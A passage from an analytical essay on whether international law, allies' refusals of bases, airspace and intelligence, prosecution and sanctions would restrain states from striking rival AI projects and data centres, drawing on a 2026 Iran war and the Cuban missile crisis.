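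Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) doubted that the distinction would hold, because the same missile site might fire at Israel one day and Bahrain the next. On 20 March Britain also allowed strikes on sites that Iran was using to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026*. Iran never accepted the distinction, and its ambassador to the UN called the British measures an act of aggression, according to Eghtesad Online's *Iran rejects UK’s self-defense excuse for complicity with US* (2026).

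Spain was stricter. Its foreign minister said that the United States could not use Spanish bases for anything outside the UN Charter, and at least 15 American aircraft, mostly refuelling tankers, left for Germany and elsewhere, Newser reported. President Donald Trump answered in early March that "we could use their base if we want", and the European Union said it was ready to defend its trade interests, according to Fortune (2026). At the end of March, Spain also closed its airspace to American planes involved in the war, a war that Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called illegal, according to PBS's *Spain closes airspace to U.S. planes involved in Iran war*. The closure forced bombers to change their routes, Channels TV reported in *Spain Shuts Airspace For US Planes Involved In Iran War* (2026).

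The United States attacked Iran despite the refusals, which delayed it, made it use more fuel and caused some diplomatic trouble. But American forces have long-range aircraft, ships and bases in many countries, and a less powerful attacker might have had to give up.

Allies can also withhold intelligence. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing some information about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were illegal. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the report false. Withholding intelligence could matter more in an attack on an AI project, because A would need to know which buildings held the important computers and copies of the model. Bases would matter less, because A could fire missiles from a submarine and might need no foreign territory in the malware and corruption cases.

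### Prosecution, war powers and sanctions

A's leaders could in theory go to prison, because aggression is a crime as well as a breach of the Charter. The International Criminal Court (ICC) defines the crime as taking part, as a leader, in an act of force whose character, gravity and scale make it a "manifest" violation of the Charter. Soldiers who carry out the order do not commit it. D'Alessandra writes that only large operations comparable to a war lead to criminal liability. A single strike on a data centre might therefore not qualify, but a campaign to destroy every large data centre in B probably would.

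The International Criminal Court cannot try nationals of states outside its founding treaty for aggression unless the Security Council refers the case. The United States, China, Russia and Israel are all outside the treaty. American worries about prosecution helped produce this exclusion. No international court has tried anyone for aggression since the trials after the Second World War.

The ICC has wider power over war crimes, because it can prosecute anyone who commits them on a member's territory. If A bombed a civilian data centre in a member state, A's commanders could face charges even though A had never joined the court. They might never be arrested, but they would have to be careful about where they travelled.

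A legislature might stop a strike more directly. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a 1973 law requires the president to end unauthorised hostilities after 60 days. Presidents of both parties have claimed wide power to start smaller operations on their own. By the end of March 2026, both houses of Congress had narrowly rejected every resolution to curb the Iran war. A one-night missile strike would be over before Congress could vote, and a president might not tell most members about a malware attack.

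Sanctions depend heavily on who has broken the law. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank assets after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Russia kept fighting. Those governments imposed nothing comparable in 2026 on the United States, which many of them rely on for their defence. A few allies have some leverage in AI, since American companies need chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. But Taiwan relies on American protection, so it is unlikely to use that leverage.

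### The attacker's own data centres

The United States and China have the greatest ability to attack foreign AI projects, and they own the most large data centres. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* explains that these are hard to protect because they are large, can't be moved, and take a lot of money and labour to replace. In September 2026, Amazon concluded that it could not restore data held only at two of the sites damaged by Iran's strikes in March.

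This gives both governments a selfish reason to support a rule against such attacks, since any right to bomb a rival's data centres would also expose their own to attack.

However, shared vulnerability did not stop Russia and Ukraine from striking each other's data centres. They were already fighting a full-scale war, so there was little peace left for the strikes to endanger. Reciprocity should work better between states that trade with each other and expect to continue. It works badly if one of them believes it is about to lose the AI race permanently, because a government that expects no future bargaining has little reason to protect its reputation.

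### How illegality affects deterrence

MAIM depends on B believing that A will carry out its threat. If everyone knows the attack would be illegal, B may reasonably expect A's allies to refuse help and A's officials to object. Leys argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* that the legality of striking first affects how a crisis escalates, partly because military lawyers advise commanders and partly because the public judges its government's actions.

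A rough calculation suggests that the law would matter only when the decision to strike is close. Suppose A's leaders value the delay from a strike at 100 points and expect to lose 80 from B's retaliation. They would attack. If they also expected to lose 30 points in bases, trade and trust because the strike was illegal, they would not, and B could ignore the threat. But if they valued the delay at 200 points because they feared extinction or conquest, they would attack despite the extra loss. The law therefore has the least effect on the most frightened governments, which are the ones MAIM's supporters expect to act.

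A could try to reduce the legal obstacles to acting against B by publishing its legal theory in advance. It might issue a memorandum stating that fully automated AI research by a hostile state is an imminent armed attack. The theory would be wrong under current law, but it would give A's officers a justification to rely on and its allies an excuse to cooperate. B might then take the threat more seriously. Publishing the theory could also commit A's president to acting, because the president would look weak if B fully automated its AI research and A did nothing.

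Other governments could copy the theory. Colman records two such warnings from 1962. Australian officials noticed that if Soviet missiles in Cuba justified a blockade, American weapons in Australia might justify a Soviet one. Harlan Cleveland, who ran the State Department's office for international organisations, feared that Moscow would use the American argument about regional bodies to justify sending its military alliance, the Warsaw Pact, against an Eastern European country seeking freedom.

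In 1968 the Soviet Union and four Warsaw Pact allies invaded Czechoslovakia to stop its reforms. The scholars Thomas Franck and Edward Weisband later argued that Soviet justifications echoed American claims about the Western Hemisphere. The American precedent probably made the invasion easier to defend, but it was not the cause. Soviet troops had already crushed a Hungarian uprising in 1956, six years before the American quarantine of Cuba.

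In the AI case, copying could be more dangerous than in 1968, because B could cite A's memorandum against A's own automated research. A could make the theory harder to abuse by adding strict conditions, such as proof that B had decided to attack. But B would then know how far it could safely go, and it could probably reach superintelligence without ever meeting those conditions.

The law might also lead A to choose sabotage it can deny. If nobody can trace malware to A, it loses no bases and faces no prosecution, even though the attack is very probably an illegal use of force. Such sabotage would kill fewer people than missiles, but it would weaken deterrence, because a government that denies an attack cannot easily use it to prove its resolve.

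### When nuclear weapons also deter an attack

If the United States never bombs a Chinese data centre, that would not show that the UN Charter restrained it, because fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation would restrain even a president who cared nothing for the law. The same applies if China never bombs an American one. Even a detailed record of the president's deliberations might not show whether the law mattered, since an adviser who calls an attack "aggression" may be worried about both the law and retaliation.

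An episode from the Cuban missile crisis shows how hard it can be to distinguish legal restraint from prudence. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Its officers had nuclear torpedoes and had lost contact with Moscow. According to Leys, the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to a launch because he believed that the Americans were not attacking, so firing would not be self-defence. Leys takes this as evidence that legality matters in a crisis. But Arkhipov may equally have been trying not to start a nuclear war, and he could have reasoned the same way if the UN Charter had never existed.

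Attacks on countries without nuclear weapons are a better test of whether the law itself restrains great powers, because the attacker has less to fear. The law did not stop the United States and Israel from attacking Iran twice in nine months, even though most international lawyers thought they had no right to. A country without nuclear weapons that hosts a foreign company's data centre would therefore be unwise to rely on the Charter alone. Its best chance of using the law to restrain a potential attacker would be to persuade that attacker's allies, before any crisis, to refuse bases, airspace and intelligence for an illegal strike.
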